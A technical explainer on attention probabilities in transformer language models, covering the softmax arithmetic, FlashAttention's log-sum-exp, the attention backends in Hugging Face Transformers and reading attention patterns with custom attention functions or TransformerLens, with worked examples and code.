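# Attention probabilities in transformer models: how to read them, change them and interpret them

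## What is an attention probability?

A transformer is the standard type of neural network for large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, updates each token's vector with information from the vectors of other tokens. An attention probability is a number between 0 and 1 that sets one token's share in the update of another token's vector.

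Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate why a language model needs such an operation in *Speech and Language Processing*. They compare two sentences about a chicken that did not cross the road, one ending "because it was too tired" and the other "because it was too wide". The word "it" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, so a single fixed vector for "it" cannot represent both meanings. A model that processes text from left to right reaches "it" before the deciding word, so in their schematic picture of one layer, "it" draws heavily on both "chicken" and "road".

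Many papers call attention probabilities "attention weights". This can be confusing, because "weights" usually also means the parameters that a network learns in training. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) stresses that those parameters stay the same from one text to the next, while the model computes new attention weights for every input. The word "probability" can also mislead, because the model doesn't sample from these numbers, although they are non-negative and sum to 1 as probabilities do. They are also different from the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next tokens at the end of its computation.

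### One head, step by step

Each token has a vector that passes through the whole network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. The feedforward part works on each token's vector separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

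The attention part consists of several heads, which run in parallel with separate parameters. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer. Its residual stream held 512 numbers per token, and each head worked with vectors of 64 numbers.

A head begins by multiplying each token's residual vector x (in current models, a normalised copy of it) by three trained matrices:

q = xW_Q,  k = xW_K,  v = xW_V

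The results are the token's query, key and value, and every token has all three. The head uses the query when it updates this token, and the key and value when it updates another token that may take information from this one.

Next the head compares queries with keys. For the token at position i, which is due for an update, and a token at position j, the attention score is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where the dot stands for the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and d is the number of entries in a query or key. A high score means that the query and the key point in similar directions, or that they are long, or both.

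Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. They suspected that, without the division, large dot products would make the softmax's gradients too small for training. For d = 64, the typical size of the dot product is 8. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a gap of 8 between two of them would become a ratio of nearly 3,000 to 1. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7 to 1.

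A left-to-right language model applies a causal mask, which replaces the score with minus infinity wherever j comes after i. The model is trained to predict the next token, and without the mask it could read that token from the input. Encoder models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, have no causal mask, so each token can attend to text before and after it.

The softmax function then turns the scores for token i into attention probabilities:

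aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The exponential makes every unmasked entry positive, and the division makes the entries for token i sum to 1. Future tokens have a score of minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, so they get a probability of exactly 0. If the model instead set their probabilities to 0 after the softmax, the remaining ones would sum to less than 1.

So far the head has moved nothing. It does so by adding up the value vectors, each multiplied by its probability, and passing the sum through an output matrix W_O, which brings it back to the size of the residual stream:

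outputᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

The model adds this output to the residual vector of token i. The feedforward part then takes the updated vector as input and adds its own output to it. The next layer repeats both steps with new queries, keys and values.

Descriptions of the architecture usually join the results of all heads end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals giving each head its own slice of the matrix and summing the results. The rearrangement changes nothing in the computation, but it is what entitles a researcher to speak of the contribution of a single head. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, adopt the same form and carry it through to the end of the network: the model's final scores for the next token are a sum of terms, one from each head, one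 from each feedforward part and one from the original embedding. (The final normalisation complicates this somewhat.)

### The table and its shape

For a text of N tokens, one head produces a table of N rows and N columns, its attention pattern. The row belongs to the token that the head is updating (the query position), the column to the token it draws on (the key position). Software usually processes several texts at once, in a batch, and stores the patterns of one layer as an array with four dimensions:

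(batch, heads, query position, key position)

Each layer has one such array. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single text yields 144 patterns. At 128 tokens, each pattern has 16,384 entries, and all 144 together have about 2.4 million. The number of entries grows with the square of the text's length. At 32,000 tokens, one pattern has over a billion entries, so fast implementations, known as fused kernels, compute the head's output without storing the whole pattern.

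Each row of a standard attention pattern sums to 1, so checking the sums helps test whether software has found the right numbers. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a library for inspecting transformers, does this automatically when a user loads a model with access to attention probabilities enabled. Some model families alter the formula, so their rows may not sum to 1.

Columns don't have to sum to 1. The sum of a column is the total attention that a token receives. It can be close to 0, or close to N if nearly every other token puts almost all of its attention on that token.

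In a causal model, every entry above the table's diagonal is zero. The first row is always 1 followed by zeros because the first token can attend only to itself, so that 1 carries no information about the text. Each later row divides the same total among more tokens, so whether a given probability is high or low depends on the row. For example, 0.09 is well below the even share of one third in row 3, but it is 90 times the even share of 0.001 in row 1,000.

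The table need not be square. In the original translation model, some heads took their queries from the translation in progress and their keys and values from the source sentence. The rows of their tables are output tokens, and the columns are source tokens.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a head is updating the third token of a text, and its scores for tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose also that the value vectors of the three tokens have lengths 0.1, 3 and 1.

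| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Length of value | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability × length | 0.067 | 0.734 | 0.090 |

Attention probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, and a token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability. Each probability is a share relative to the other available tokens, not a measure of how well one query matches one key. If someone masks token 1, the remaining scores are 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.731 and 0.269. Token 2 now has three times its former probability, although its key and score have not changed.

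As the bottom row of the table shows, token 1 contributes least to the output even though it receives two thirds of the attention, because its value vector is close to zero. Token 2 receives about a quarter of the attention but adds by far the longest vector to the sum. Ranking the tokens by attention probability therefore gives the order 1, 2, 3, while ranking them by their contribution to the output gives 2, 3, 1.

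*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to this case by measuring the length of each token's vector after both the value and output matrices had acted on it. This is more exact than measuring the value alone, because the output matrix can stretch or shrink a value before it reaches the residual stream. (The three-token example assumes that it does neither.) In BERT-base, over 992 passages from Wikipedia, these lengths typically varied by about 22 percent around a head's average. In the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, a factor of thirteen. The three-token example exaggerates the effect for clarity, with a factor of thirty between tokens 1 and 2.

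The length of a token's contribution doesn't determine its effect either, because the head adds vectors, and the sum depends on their directions. The contributions of tokens 2 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.824 if they point in the same direction and 0.644 if they point in opposite directions. Whether the result changes the model's answer depends on what later layers do with its direction.

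### The two circuits of a head

The example works because probabilities and values come from different matrices. Elhage and colleagues use this separation to describe attention heads in general. They multiply the query and key matrices into one matrix, the query-key circuit, which takes two residual vectors and returns their score, and so determines where the head gets information from. They also multiply the value and output matrices into one, the value-output circuit ("OV circuit" in their paper), which determines what information the head moves. It takes a token's residual vector and returns what the head would add at another position if it gave that token its full attention.

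One can change the attention probabilities without changing the values, and vice versa. In the example, altering the value matrix to raise the length of token 1's value from 0.1 to 10 would make token 1 the largest contributor and leave all three probabilities unchanged.

A thought experiment in the same paper shows this separation more clearly. A model runs once, and every attention pattern is saved. It then runs again, with each head using its saved pattern instead of computing a new one. If the model has only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the final scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the heads' remaining operations are all multiplication and addition.

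The separation causes errors in very small models. Elhage and colleagues studied language models with one attention layer and no feedforward parts. A head in these models can complete a phrase by attending from the current token to an earlier one. For example, it may raise the chance of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its query-key circuit links "keep" with both "in" and "at", while its value-output circuit links "keep" with both "mind" and "bay", regardless of the current token. The head must therefore also raise the chance of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights. The attention pattern doesn't reveal them, because the head attends from "in" to "keep" whichever ending it promotes.

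An attention pattern is computed within a single layer by the query-key circuit alone. Its rows and columns are labelled with tokens, but in later layers the residual vector at each position also holds information from other tokens. In the chicken example, suppose that "it" attends to "chicken" in an early layer, and "tired" attends to "it" in a later one. Information about the chicken has then reached "tired" through the residual vector at "it", even though the later pattern may show a probability near 0 between "tired" and "chicken".

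Brunner and colleagues object to the common practice of drawing attention as lines between words, because beyond the input layer the lines connect "mixtures of multiple words". They used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector in BERT. A token's share in its own vector fell steadily with depth, but usually remained larger than any other token's. Labelling each vector with its token is therefore not arbitrary, and the labels are most trustworthy in the first layers.

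Mixing affects the attention pattern as well as the information that travels along it. Queries and keys in later layers come from vectors that earlier heads have written to, so a head may attend to a position because of something an earlier head placed there, and its own pattern doesn't show this. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, largely accept this point. A recent overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), treats attention as evidence of where information may travel, but not of what that information represents, how the model transforms it or whether the prediction needed it.

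## Why do most models not return their attention probabilities by default?

A researcher can read an attention pattern only if the software stores it, and most software that runs language models no longer does. The next step of the computation uses the heads' output, not the probabilities, so fast implementations compute the probabilities in small pieces and overwrite each piece after using it. This saves a great deal of memory and the time the processor would spend writing the pattern out and reading it back.

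### What it costs to store every pattern

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly have 32 layers of 32 heads each. For 1,024 tokens, one head's attention pattern has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, which take up 2.1 MB at 2 bytes each.

| Tokens | One head | One layer (32 heads) | Whole model (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.1 MB | 67 MB | 2.1 GB |
| 8,192 | 134 MB | 4.3 GB | 137 GB |
| 131,072 | 34 GB | 1.1 TB | 35 TB |

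Nvidia's A100, a widely used graphics processor (GPU), has at most 80 GB of main memory, which must also hold the model's parameters. By contrast, if each head works with vectors of 128 numbers, the heads' combined output for a layer at 8,192 tokens takes 67 MB, one sixty-fourth as much as the layer's patterns.

Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, do the same sum for 100,000 tokens and arrive at 20 GB for a single pattern. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, has 34 layers of 8 heads, so all its patterns would need 5.44 TB. (The paper prints 3.84 TB, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

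Eager attention, the plain implementation, computes the full pattern of one layer and can discard it before the next layer starts, so it needs memory for only one layer's pattern at a time. That is manageable at 8,192 tokens but far too much at 131,072. Training needs more memory because computing gradients uses every layer's probabilities again, and a plain implementation keeps them all until then.

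### How FlashAttention avoids storing the pattern

Most fast implementations now follow the method introduced in *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022). It is based on the observation that a GPU often spends more time moving numbers than calculating with them. An A100 GPU has a large main memory that transfers 1.5 to 2 TB per second and a small on-chip memory, 192 KB for each of its 108 processing units, that transfers about 19 TB per second. Plain attention writes all the scores to main memory, reads them back to compute the softmax, writes all the probabilities, and reads those back to multiply them by the values.

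FlashAttention does all of this in one fused kernel, a single GPU program that keeps the intermediate numbers on the chip. The difficulty is the softmax, since each probability depends on the sum over its whole row, and a long row doesn't fit on the chip. The solution is to work through the row in blocks and correct the running result whenever a new block changes the picture. In the order used by Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, the kernel does the following:

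1. It loads a block of queries. For each query it sets a running maximum m to minus infinity, and a running sum ℓ and a running output to zero.
2. It loads a block of keys and values and computes the scores for this tile, the small rectangle of the pattern where the two blocks meet.
3. If the tile contains a score above m, the kernel raises m to that score and multiplies ℓ and the running output by exp(old m − new m).
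4. For every score s in the tile, it adds exp(s − m) to ℓ, and exp(s − m) times the value vector to the running output.
5. It overwrites the tile and repeats steps 2 to 4 with the next block of keys and values.
6. After the last block, it divides the running output by ℓ and writes the result to main memory, together with one further number per query, L = m + log ℓ.

Subtracting the maximum prevents overflow. Without it, even a score of 12 would give an exponential of about 163,000, more than the 16-bit format float16 can hold.

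The three-token example from the previous section, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, shows that the corrections give the right result. Suppose the kernel processes tokens 2 and 3 first (the order doesn't affect the result). Then m = 1, ℓ = 1 + 0.368 = 1.368, and the running output is v₂ + 0.368v₃. The kernel then processes token 1, which has a score of 2. This raises the maximum to 2, so the kernel multiplies both ℓ and the running output by exp(1 − 2) = 0.368 before adding the new terms. Now ℓ = 0.503 + 1 = 1.503, and the running output is v₁ + 0.368v₂ + 0.135v₃. Dividing by 1.503 gives 0.665v₁ + 0.245v₂ + 0.090v₃, with the same probabilities as before.

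The three probabilities never existed side by side in this procedure. While the kernel handles a tile, it holds only exponentials relative to the maximum so far, and the final denominator isn't available until the last tile. Even code inside the kernel would therefore read unfinished numerators instead of attention probabilities.

Dao and colleagues measured the gain on GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model, using a batch of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each. For the forward and backward pass together, FlashAttention moved 4.4 GB to and from main memory and took 7.3 milliseconds, while plain attention moved 40.3 GB and took 41.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention was faster even though it performed 13 percent more arithmetic. At this length the attention patterns of one layer would still have fitted into memory, so speed alone was reason enough to stop storing them. With FlashAttention, memory use grows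 only in proportion to the input's length, but the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the length, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out.

### Recovering probabilities afterwards

The number L that the kernel saves for each query is the log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in the row. (The 2022 version saved m and ℓ separately; Dao merged them a year later.) It contains all that is missing from a single score:

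aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ − Lᵢ)

In the example, L = 2 + log 1.503 = 2.408, so token 2, with its score of 1, has a probability of exp(1 − 2.408) = 0.245. FlashAttention uses the same formula during training. The backward pass needs the probabilities again, so the kernel recomputes them tile by tile from the queries, the keys and L, which accounts for the additional arithmetic.

A researcher who saves the queries, keys and log-sum-exps can do the same after a run. With vectors of 128 numbers, recovering one entry takes 128 multiplications, and recovering a whole pattern takes about half the arithmetic of the head's original attention computation. At 8,192 tokens, the queries and keys of one layer take 134 MB and the log-sum-exps about 1 MB, compared with 4.3 GB for the patterns. At 131,072 tokens, all three take 69 GB across 32 layers, compared with 35 TB for the patterns. Many current models need less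 storage for keys because several heads share one set.

L is more useful for computing part of a row than a complete row, because anyone who has all the scores can add up the exponentials. For example, computing how strongly tokens 90,000 to 90,100 attend to tokens 500 to 600 requires only the scores between those two groups and the first group's 101 values of L, without using any other keys.

The recomputed scores have to match the ones the kernel used, so the researcher has to save queries and keys after the model applies its position encoding (many models rotate both vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position) and use the same scaling and mask. Row sums can reveal a mismatch, but only if the researcher computes the probabilities with the kernel's own L, because a softmax over the recomputed scores always sums to 1, even if the scores are wrong.

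Only some kernels return L, the log-sum-exp, to the user. The documentation for PyTorch 2.13, the software library underlying most of this work, describes an option in its FlexAttention function that returns L and the maximum score. L is one number per text, head and query position. PyTorch still labels the function a prototype. The FlashAttention-4 code hosted by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and software, has a similar option, but gradients can't pass through the returned value.

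OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss needs an additional correction because the softmax in each head includes a learned extra term, which takes up part of the probability without belonging to any token in the text. According to Hugging Face's *GptOss* notes for Transformers 5.12.0, the library applies this term after FlexAttention has finished, using the returned log-sum-exp, L. If the extra term is b, the denominator is exp(L) + exp(b). Using L alone would make every probability too high, even though the rows would sum to 1 and look correct.

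### The backends in Hugging Face Transformers

Hugging Face's Transformers library is the usual way to run an open-weight model for research. It lets users choose among several implementations of attention, called backends. The table follows *Attention backends* in the library's documentation for version 5.12.0 and adds a column on what each backend can return.

| Backend | How it computes attention | Can it return the probabilities? |
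|---|---|---|
| eager | Plain matrix multiplication and softmax | Yes |
| sdpa (the default) | PyTorch's built-in function, which picks a fast kernel for the hardware | No |
| flash_attention_2, flash_attention_3 | Fused kernels that work in tiles | No |
| flex_attention | Kernels that PyTorch compiles for custom patterns, such as sliding windows | No, but PyTorch's function can return the log-sum-exp |
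| Paged versions of sdpa, flash_attention_2, flash_attention_3 and eager | The same methods, with keys and values stored in small pages, for serving many requests | Not the fused ones; paged eager does compute the pattern |

The documentation of VeOmni, a training framework, also lists flash_attention_4 as a choice in Transformers 5.9.0, although Hugging Face's own table omits it. The list will probably keep changing, but whether a backend can return the pattern will still depend on whether it computes the pattern in full.

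This sometimes surprises people who didn't set out to study attention. In *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a developer wanted to speed up Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, but found that the fast backends didn't work with word-level timestamps. Whisper's timestamps depend on its attention patterns, which show what part of the recording each word draws on. A fused kernel doesn't store these patterns, so the option for returning attention can't simply collect existing numbers, as the developer had assumed.

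### Why eager attention changes the outputs slightly

FlashAttention is exact in the sense that it evaluates the same formula as plain attention. The outputs differ in the last digits because computers round after each operation and the two methods add the numbers in a different order. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Kernels usually keep their running sums in a more precise format, which makes the effect much smaller but doesn't eliminate it. An eager implementation may also round the probabilities to 16 bits before it multiplies them by the values, while a fused kernel at that point works with exponentials that it hasn't yet divided by their sum.

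This is harmless for most purposes. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with FlashAttention and with two existing implementations, and all three reached a perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) of 18.2. Low-precision training can be more fragile, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses cases where it fails with FlashAttention.

When a model generates text, a rounding difference between backends can reverse the order of two candidate tokens with almost the same score. The texts generated with the two backends then diverge from that token on. A researcher who wants to explain a particular answer should therefore check that the model still gives it under eager attention. Experiments that compare a model's normal run with one where an internal value was changed need the same backend for both runs. Otherwise, a small measured effect may come from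 the backend.

Larger discrepancies usually have another cause. A user on the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions* found that GPT-2's outputs changed between versions 4.41 and 4.42 of Transformers, probably because SDPA had become the default. Switching back to eager attention restored the old outputs. The changes affected only the masked positions, which hold the filler tokens that make all texts in a batch equally long. Real tokens don't attend to those positions, so the change was harmless unless someone averaged the outputs over all positions, including the filler.

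Masks can also fail when a user switches backends. In version 5.12.0, SDPA accepts either a boolean mask or a numerical mask that it adds to the scores, eager accepts only a numerical mask, and FlashAttention-2 and FlexAttention require formats of their own. In a numerical mask, 0 leaves a token available and minus infinity blocks it. If a user supplies the more familiar 1 for "keep" and 0 for "block", the software blocks nothing and raises no error.

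### Long inputs

Ordinary hardware cannot run eager attention at 100,000 tokens, so a researcher has to choose which part of the attention pattern to keep. A few rows are often enough. A model predicts the next token from the last position, so the last row of each head's pattern shows where that head drew information from at that step. At 131,072 tokens, one row from each of the 1,024 heads takes 268 MB in total.

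These rows also take little compute. During generation, the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache and computes a query only for the new token, so each step produces just one row per head, even with eager attention. Transformers 5.12.0 can switch backends without reloading the model, so in principle a user can process a long prompt with a fused kernel, then switch to eager attention and read the rows of the generated tokens as they appear. A user can also register a custom attention function that runs a fused kernel and separately computes the chosen rows. Hugging Face warns that such a function needs a matching mask function. Without one, the library passes no mask, and tokens may attend to later tokens without any error message.

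Storing only selected layers and heads helps at moderate lengths. If earlier experiments have identified five heads to study, their full patterns at 8,192 tokens take 0.7 GB. At 131,072 tokens, even one head needs 34 GB, so it is also necessary to select rows or summarise the pattern. Software can use the log-sum-exp to recover a block of 32 by 32 entries, record its average, and discard the block. This reduces storage from 34 GB to 34 MB per head, but takes as much arithmetic as computing the full pattern. Averaging also hides isolated links. If one token puts all its attention on one other token and the rest of the block is zero, the block's average is below 0.001.

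Rosser and colleagues avoid computing most of the attention pattern. For each block of queries, their algorithm, Stream, divides the keys into k stretches. It splits every stretch in half, estimates the highest score in each half, keeps the k halves with the highest estimates and repeats until each one is a single block. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the input. They then search for the smallest k for which the model, restricted to the selected blocks, still produces its original next two tokens. They keep the full pattern in the first three layers, because attention there is more spread out.

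They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, with reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and could drop 97 to 99 percent of the links between tokens. In a second test, Gemma 3 1B still found a sentence hidden in a long text after the algorithm had removed 90 to 96 percent of the links. The longest input in these tests had 20,000 tokens, although the paper presents the method as suitable for contexts of a million.

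Stream returns a map of links that suffice for two tokens of output. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for it, and the two-token criterion is lenient. The search evaluates each stretch by its first block of keys, so it may discard a stretch whose important token comes later. In the hidden-sentence test, heavy pruning caused failures above 8,000 tokens when the sentence was near the end. The probabilities that remain in any pruned pattern are also higher than in the original model, as in the three-token example with token 1 masked. Dividing by the full sum, which the log-sum-exp from an ordinary run provides, corrects this for a given set of queries and keys.

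It is still unclear whether sparse attention preserves a model's abilities in general. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) tested methods that need no retraining on models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, with inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, because earlier evaluations had been too small to show how robust such methods are. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further until it uses few links. A version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, kept about 0.4 percent of its links active at 8,192 tokens. It scored 0.919 and 0.922 on two retrieval tasks, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for a version with ordinary attention. Such a sparse pattern is much easier to store and read, but it describes the retrained model, and the original may have solved the task differently. The paper calls interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

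### Served and closed models

Companies that offer a model to many users run it on a serving engine, software built for speed. In vLLM, a popular open-source engine, the operator selects a backend such as FlashAttention when starting the server, as *Attention Backend Feature Support* explains. The backend determines how the server computes attention. Users receive only text and, if they ask for it, the log-probabilities of tokens.

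If the served model has open weights, this is only an inconvenience. A researcher can load the same weights in Transformers and feed in the prompt and the answer together as one text. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier rows, so a single run reproduces the patterns of the whole conversation, apart from numerical differences. The text has to match token for token, including any hidden instructions the server added. Servers often compress the weights to save memory, in which case the researcher would need the same compressed version.

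As of 2026, the companies behind closed models such as GPT and Claude provide text through their APIs, and in some cases token log-probabilities, but not attention patterns or the queries and keys from which a user could compute them. Even a willing provider would find the size an obstacle, because a model of the shape in the first table would produce 268 MB of attention probabilities for each new token in a context of 131,072 tokens. The patterns would also reveal the number of layers and heads, which many companies keep secret. Asking a chatbot which words it attended to doesn't help, because the reply is generated text and not a reading of the probabilities.

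## How are attention probabilities read out of an open-weight model?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with software that keeps its attention patterns. The simplest way is to use the option in Hugging Face's Transformers library that returns the patterns along with the model's output. A researcher can also supply a custom attention function, or use TransformerLens or NNsight, two libraries for inspecting models while they run. All of these methods except the custom function require eager attention, because a fused kernel never holds a complete pattern. Layers and heads in the code below are numbered from 0, so layer 5 is the sixth layer and head 3 is the fourth head.

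### The output_attentions option

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager")

inputs = tokenizer("The cat sat on the mat", return_tensors="pt")
outputs = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
pattern = outputs.attentions[5][0, 3]      # layer 5, first text, head 3
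```

In Hugging Face Transformers, `outputs.attentions` holds one array per layer, with dimensions (batch, heads, query position, key position). The documentation lists the field as optional, and users get the attention probabilities only if they request them.

When a model generates text, the result has one more level. Hugging Face describes it as one entry per generated token, each containing one array per layer:

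```python
result = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=5, output_attentions=True,
                        return_dict_in_generate=True)
row = result.attentions[2][5][0, 3, -1]    # third new token, layer 5, head 3
```

The arrays differ in size because the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then each new token in a separate pass. With a 6-token prompt, each head's table in the first entry is 6 by 6, and its last row holds the probabilities used in predicting the first new token. Each later entry has one row per head, with 7 columns in the second entry and 8 in the third. The last new token has no row, because generation ends before the model processes it. Generating five new tokens therefore gives 10 rows per head for a text of 11 tokens.

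Encoder-decoder models such as Google's T5, which read a text with one stack of layers and write the answer with another, return separate fields for the encoder, the decoder and the cross-attention between them. The number of cross-attention entries often confuses users. In the forum question *What the tokens are cross attentions output for?*, a T5 user counted 35 output tokens but only 34 entries. The extra token is probably the start token, which the decoder receives rather than generates. Beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and returns the best, can cause a larger mismatch, which a user with four beams asked about in *T5: why do we have more tokens expressed via cross attentions than the decoded sequence?* The search can continue after it has found the winning text, and the winner may have moved between beams along the way. It is usually easier to feed the finished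 text back through the model in a single pass and read the complete table.

The example sets eager attention because the default backend, SDPA, doesn't return patterns. Transformers has handled requests for patterns differently over time. In version 4, each backend originally had its own class. Llama's SDPA class fell back to the eager computation when a user requested patterns with `output_attentions`. Whisper's SDPA and FlashAttention classes reported that option as incompatible, according to the forum question *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*.

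Later releases of version 4 use one attention class per model, which calls the backend named in the configuration. The class name therefore no longer identifies the backend, which misled the user who posted *Issue with LlamaSdpaAttention Not Being Utilized*. In version 4.48.3, the user chose SDPA, but printing the Llama model still showed the class `LlamaAttention`, as if the setting had had no effect. The backend's name is stored in `model.config._attn_implementation`.

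Version 5, released in January 2026, keeps this design. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* explains that the eager code stays in each model's file, while the other backends are in a shared registry called AttentionInterface. A function in this registry returns the heads' output and, optionally, the attention probabilities. A fused backend has no probabilities to return, so a user should expect `None` instead. Hugging Face's guide to the backends in version 5.12.0 doesn't describe this case, so requesting eager attention is safer than relying on a fallback to it.

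A few models used to select a backend automatically. ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures, ran FlashAttention whenever the package was installed, so the same script could use different backends on two computers. Hugging Face's *Route ESMFold2 plain self-attention through the v5 attention interface* made SDPA the default and FlashAttention opt-in.

Models that handle both images and text can use a different attention backend for each part. Loading such a model with `attn_implementation={"text_config": "eager"}` makes the text part's attention probabilities available and leaves the vision part on SDPA.

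### A custom attention function

AttentionInterface also accepts functions that users write themselves. Such a function receives the queries, keys and values of all heads in a layer. In Llama and similar models, the queries and keys arrive with the position encoding already applied, so the function can compute any part of the pattern. The following example runs SDPA as usual and computes only the last row of each pattern separately, which makes it practical for texts that are too long for eager attention:

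```python
from transformers.masking_utils import sdpa_mask
from transformers.integrations.sdpa_attention import sdpa_attention_forward
from transformers import AttentionMaskInterface, AttentionInterface

last_rows = {}

def sdpa_with_last_row(module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs):
    keys = key.repeat_interleave(query.shape[1] // key.shape[1], dim=1)
    scores = query[:, :, -1:] @ keys.transpose(2, 3) * kwargs["scaling"]
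    last_rows[module.layer_idx] = scores.float().softmax(-1).detach().cpu()
    return sdpa_attention_forward(module, query, key, value,
                                  attention_mask, **kwargs)

AttentionInterface.register("sdpa_with_last_row", sdpa_with_last_row)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("sdpa_with_last_row", sdpa_mask)
model.set_attn_implementation("sdpa_with_last_row")
```

The function first copies the keys, because in many models several heads share one set. It then computes the scores for the last query, dividing by √d as usual, and applies the softmax. It doesn't need a causal mask for the last row, since the last token may attend to every token before it, but it would have to apply one for any other row. The example assumes a single text without padding and a model that uses the standard attention formula. A sliding window or an additional term in the softmax would make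 the stored numbers wrong without affecting the model's output. During generation, each new token overwrites the stored rows, so a user who wants all of them has to collect them in a list.

The second registration, which is easy to forget, supplies the matching mask function. It must use the same name as the attention function. Otherwise Transformers passes `None` as the mask, and a function that computes attention with plain matrix multiplication silently loses the causal mask, the padding mask and any sliding window.

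In May 2026, Hugging Face added a warning to its documentation that changing a model's attention function can remove the causal mask. *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*, the commit that added the warning, followed a recent project in which its contributor lost the mask after changing a minor detail of a model's attention. Without the mask, every position can see the token it is supposed to predict, which the commit message describes as "the model starts to cheat". If a model predicts text much better after a change of attention function, a missing mask is the first thing to suspect.

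### TransformerLens

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, gives researchers access to a model's internal values through hooks. A hook is code that a user attaches to a point in the computation to read or replace the value there.

For its first two major versions, the library had its own implementation of the transformer, HookedTransformer, and converted each supported model's parameters to fit it. The hooks had the same names in every model, so code for one model also worked on the others. But someone had to adapt each new architecture by hand, and any difference from the original code could cause errors. When version 2.0 came out, the library covered about two dozen model families.

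*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), announced on 17 April 2026, takes a different approach. Its new TransformerBridge loads the original Hugging Face model and wraps it. An adapter for each architecture records which parts of the model are attention, feedforward and so on, and attaches hooks with uniform names. Version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Larson, the library's main maintainer, intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version.

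```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The cat sat on the mat")
scores = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_attn_scores"]     # before the softmax
pattern = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"]        # after the softmax
```

The attention scores before the softmax show whether a token's probability fell because its own score fell or because another token's score rose. Printing one table of scores before using them shows whether the positions of future tokens already contain minus infinity. If they don't, the causal mask has not been applied, and a softmax over these scores would give future tokens some of the probability.

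TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists four dimensions for the scores but only three for the pattern, omitting the batch dimension. Code that expects four would mistake the head dimension for the batch dimension, so this shape is worth printing too. According to the same page, the pattern has gone through "NaN handling". NaN ("not a number") results from dividing 0 by 0, for example when a mask blocks every entry in a padding token's row. If the library replaces NaNs with zeros, such rows sum to 0 even though nothing is wrong.

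Although the bridge wraps the original model, its own code computes some of the attention patterns. For models such as GPT-2, which compute queries, keys and values with one large matrix, the bridge separates the three, computes the pattern from the scores, and applies it to the values. TransformerLens has a verification suite that compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model, and it publishes the results in its list of supported models.

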